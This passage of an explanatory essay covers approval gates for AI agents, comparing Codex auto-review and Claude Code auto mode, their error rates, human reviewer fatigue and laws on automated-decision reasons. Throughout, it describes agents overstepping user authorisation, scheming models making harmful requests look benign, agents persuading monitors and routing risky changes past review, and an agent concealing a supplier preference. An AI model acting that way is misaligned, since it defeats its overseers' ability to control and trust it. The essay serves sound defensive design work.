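The accounts agent's original note would fail at once, because it contained a verdict but no explanation. A better justification for the same payment might include these claims, whose details are invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence | Who could have changed the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1182 is open for €4,200 | Purchase order | Purchasing staff |
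| The goods arrived on 3 March | Delivery record | Warehouse staff |
| The supplier's account ends in 0417, as it did for the last payment | Supplier record and bank statement | Finance staff and the bank |
| The company has not already paid for this order | Bank statement | The bank |
| The invoice is genuine | None | Not applicable |

The last claim fails the first test, so the agent has to remove it. The payment is justified without it, because the company owes the money once it has ordered and received the goods. Even if the emailed invoice were a forgery, this payment would go to the real supplier for goods it delivered. The decision no longer depends on the opaque verdict, which is better than explaining the verdict.

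For the second test, the fresh reviewer reads the remaining four claims and states what the company owes, to whom and into which account. Ordinary software compares the answer with the agent's request. If the agent had left out the delivery, a careful reviewer would answer that nothing was due yet. When the reviewer is a model, the company can repeat the test. If only six of ten runs arrive at the same payment, the text leaves part of the decision unexplained. A person or a different model is a better reviewer than a copy of the agent, which might fill a gap in the text the same way the agent did.

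Under the third test, the gate permits one payment of €4,200 to the account ending in 0417, against order 1182. It doesn't let the agent update the supplier's bank details or pay the supplier's other invoices, even if those steps seem reasonable.

An agent that writes its own case for an action can still leave out facts that weaken that case. Every claim in the table could be true even if someone changed the supplier's bank details before the last payment and the agent didn't mention it. The company should therefore decide in advance which questions the agent must answer, including ones that could count against approval, such as when the account number last changed.

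A payment that passes all three tests is defensible, but the company doesn't know why the agent made it. Suppose the agent favors one supplier without saying so, and pays it on the day its goods arrive while the others wait a month. Each payment has a sound justification, so a reviewer who examines them one at a time will approve them all. Someone would have to compare payment dates across suppliers to see the preference.

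### What triggers review in coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of the approval systems used daily in their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Both agents originally relied on users to approve risky steps, and both now offer a mode in which a separate model does this instead.

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for this mode, anything the sandbox permits goes ahead without review. The reviewer checks the agent's requests to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network, edit files outside the sandbox, open a new website or use certain connected apps.

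According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code sorts actions by type. Tools that only read or search run freely, as do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and tasks for helper agents go to a classifier, unless the user has already allowed that specific kind of action.

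| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results, proposed action | User's messages and tool calls, including the proposed action |
| What it doesn't see | Private chain of thought | Agent's messages and reasoning, tool results |
| When repeated denials stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

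In both designs, the reviewer mainly looks for evidence that the user authorised the action, and doesn't rely on a written justification from the agent. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. OpenAI's reviewer considers the user's intent along with the security policy and the likely damage.

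After a denial, both systems give the agent a reason and tell it to find a safer route. This keeps long jobs moving, but it also reveals to the agent what the reviewer objects to. The limits on repeated denials partly address that risk. OpenAI also lets a user overrule a denial, which is close to the third test above. The user's approval covers only one retry of the exact action the reviewer denied, and the reviewer can still refuse.

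### How often the reviewers are wrong

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical batch of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

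These figures show how rarely the system interrupts anyone, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure the reviewer's accuracy, OpenAI used test sets, most of them artificial, with known answers. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of actions that resulted from planted instructions. The second figure covers only running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data to outsiders. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the extra misses minor. On a third set, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful runs.

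Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model evaluates it again, this time with written reasoning. The table lists the published error rates.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks harmless actions (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
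| Misses real cases of overstepping (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses artificial data leaks (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also dismisses some correct ones. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic because it comes from actions Claude attempted in employees' sessions. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

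In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history, although the request supported only a smaller action. An accounts reviewer could make the same mistake by treating a manager's approval of one payment as approval of the next.

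Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with artificial misbehaviour. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The main improvement was to give the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Ambiguous requests are harder than ordinary ones, so the 81% figure isn't a better estimate of everyday performance than 17%. However, many of the risky changes in the stress test never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files, so a more accurate classifier would not have caught them.

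The rule that decides which actions need review therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the reviewer. In the accounts department, the rule might treat editing a supplier's record as routine but paying the supplier as risky. An agent could then change the account number without review and request a payment that matched the altered record.

### Whether to show the reviewer the agent's reasoning

Both companies withhold the agent's private reasoning from the reviewer. OpenAI doesn't explain why in its documentation, but Anthropic says it wants to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might claim, for example, that the user had implicitly approved a step earlier. The classifier did worse on cases of overstepping when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest of these cases when it saw only tool calls, but then it also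 blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The experiment supports Anthropic's design but doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion. It added messages and tool results together, and Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is also easier to read. The Mythos 5 result is stronger evidence that reasoning can persuade a monitor, though it concerns a single incident.

Withholding tool results is a bigger problem for payments than for code. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for protection against planted instructions. A payment reviewer couldn't accept it, because its main task is to check where the account number came from. The reviewer could instead fetch the supplier record itself. Codex's reviewer can make such read-only checks,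 although OpenAI says it rarely does. In separate work on automated code review, OpenAI found that a reviewer with access to the whole repository and the ability to run the code caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms.

The argument for showing the reasoning is that some misconduct can't be detected without it. In developers' tests, monitors generally caught more misconduct when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look benign or cause damage inside the sandbox. They want chain-of-thought monitoring to cover that risk. Anthropic agrees that the two methods complement each other, because an approval gate can block a harmful action even when the reasoning showed no sign of harm, and a monitor can detect harmful intent behind an action that looks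 fine.

It is probably best to split the work between two reviewers. One monitor reads the raw reasoning and can raise an alarm but can't approve anything. A second reviewer decides on the action from the request, the records and a justification that gives evidence for every claim. Persuasive wording then has less effect, because the second reviewer can check each claim against the evidence. Neither company's account tests this arrangement. Anthropic's comparison covers everything the agent wrote during the job, not a short justification written to be checked.

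Microsoft has proposed putting a duty on the model instead. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

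A ban on hiding reasoning would be valuable if models followed it, but it is hard to enforce. A model that judges an invoice in a single forward pass leaves its reasons out of the text without hiding anything. Enforcing the ban by grading the reasoning during training could also backfire, as penalties for mentioning cheating did. An approval system doesn't depend on the model's sincerity, because it can refuse a payment whose stated reasons are inadequate.

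### Reviewer fatigue

Companies introduced automated reviewers largely because people had stopped paying attention to the permission prompts they were approving. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts in an earlier account and 97% in its August 2026 account. Most requests are harmless, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice harmful requests, someone has to plant some among the prompts they review.

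A research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate didn't change with session length.

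Requiring both a person and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just six commands that auto mode let through. When people pay that little attention, their approval adds almost nothing to an automated check.

The study probably makes human reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The difference was smaller in real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to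 production systems.

Frequent approval prompts also lead people to bypass the checks or turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had similarly allowed every command beginning with "python".

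People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A clerk who reviews one list of the day's unusual payments, with reasons, may therefore catch more than one who clicks through every payment as it arises.

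Fatigue also changes the decision rule, because each request lowers *d*₂ for the requests after it. Suppose the testers' rates carried over to payments, and one of the 20 largest payments of the day was fraudulent. A clerk who reviewed only those 20 would have about a 17% chance of catching it. If the clerk reviewed 200 payments and the large ones came at the end, the chance would be about 5%. The extra 180 reviews would have taken time and made the company less safe. Both chances are low, so the clerk should have help, such as software that checks every claim against the records and shows only the mismatches.

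### What the law accepts as a reason

Lenders and credit agencies have long had to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Their experience is useful evidence about the effects of requiring reasons, although the laws they follow mostly call for an explanation after the decision rather than before it, as an approval gate does.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice. The duty also covers some other unfavourable decisions, such as closing an account, and applies whether a person or a machine decides. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

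The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. This suits a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, because the lender can calculate which factors lowered the applicant's score the most. A language model's written reasons don't come from such a calculation, so a requirement to state the principal reasons is much harder to meet truthfully.

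The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted "decision" broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Under that judgment, an automated credit score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person.

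The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns whether the stated reasons were true. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, yet the actual profiling had led to the refusal. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information was false.

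The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company would also have to explain any difference between the result it had given her and the real one. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

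That suggestion resembles the hint experiments, because someone can test a claim about what would have changed the outcome. If a lender says that another €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, an inspector with access to the system can rerun it with the higher income. Such a statement can still be incomplete when several reasons were each sufficient, but a false one is easier to expose than a false general description of the logic.

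To let the customer check the explanation, an expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive more information, including the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU didn't adopt this list, but it ruled that a company can't simply refuse to disclose information because of trade secrets. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official could therefore compare the explanation with the system even if the customer couldn't.

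Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person or organisation makes using the output of a listed high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses credit or job applicants. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right also covers partly automated decisions, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

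| Law | What triggers the duty | What counts as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| US adverse-action rules | A refusal of credit or certain other unfavourable credit decisions | The specific principal factors the lender used |
| GDPR | A solely automated decision with legal or similar effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

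Article 86 requires the least information about how the system works internally. A bank could truthfully report that an AI system recommended refusing an application and that a clerk agreed because of the applicant's debts, without establishing what led to the recommendation.

None of these laws requires a company to publish how often its stated reasons turn out to be true. The Austrian case suggests that an official-looking explanation can be wrong, but one dispute can't show how often that happens. It also shows how slowly such errors come to light. A court decided in the customer's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the company had to tell her. An approval gate can test the reasons before a payment is made, when a false one is still easy to correct.

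Most of the accounts agent's payments would fall outside all three laws, because they concern debts between companies rather than decisions about individuals. The company could still borrow the idea of stating what would have changed the outcome, by requiring the agent to name the changes to the records that would have stopped the payment, such as a missing delivery or a new account number. Software could then make each change in a copy of the system and check whether the agent still asked to pay.
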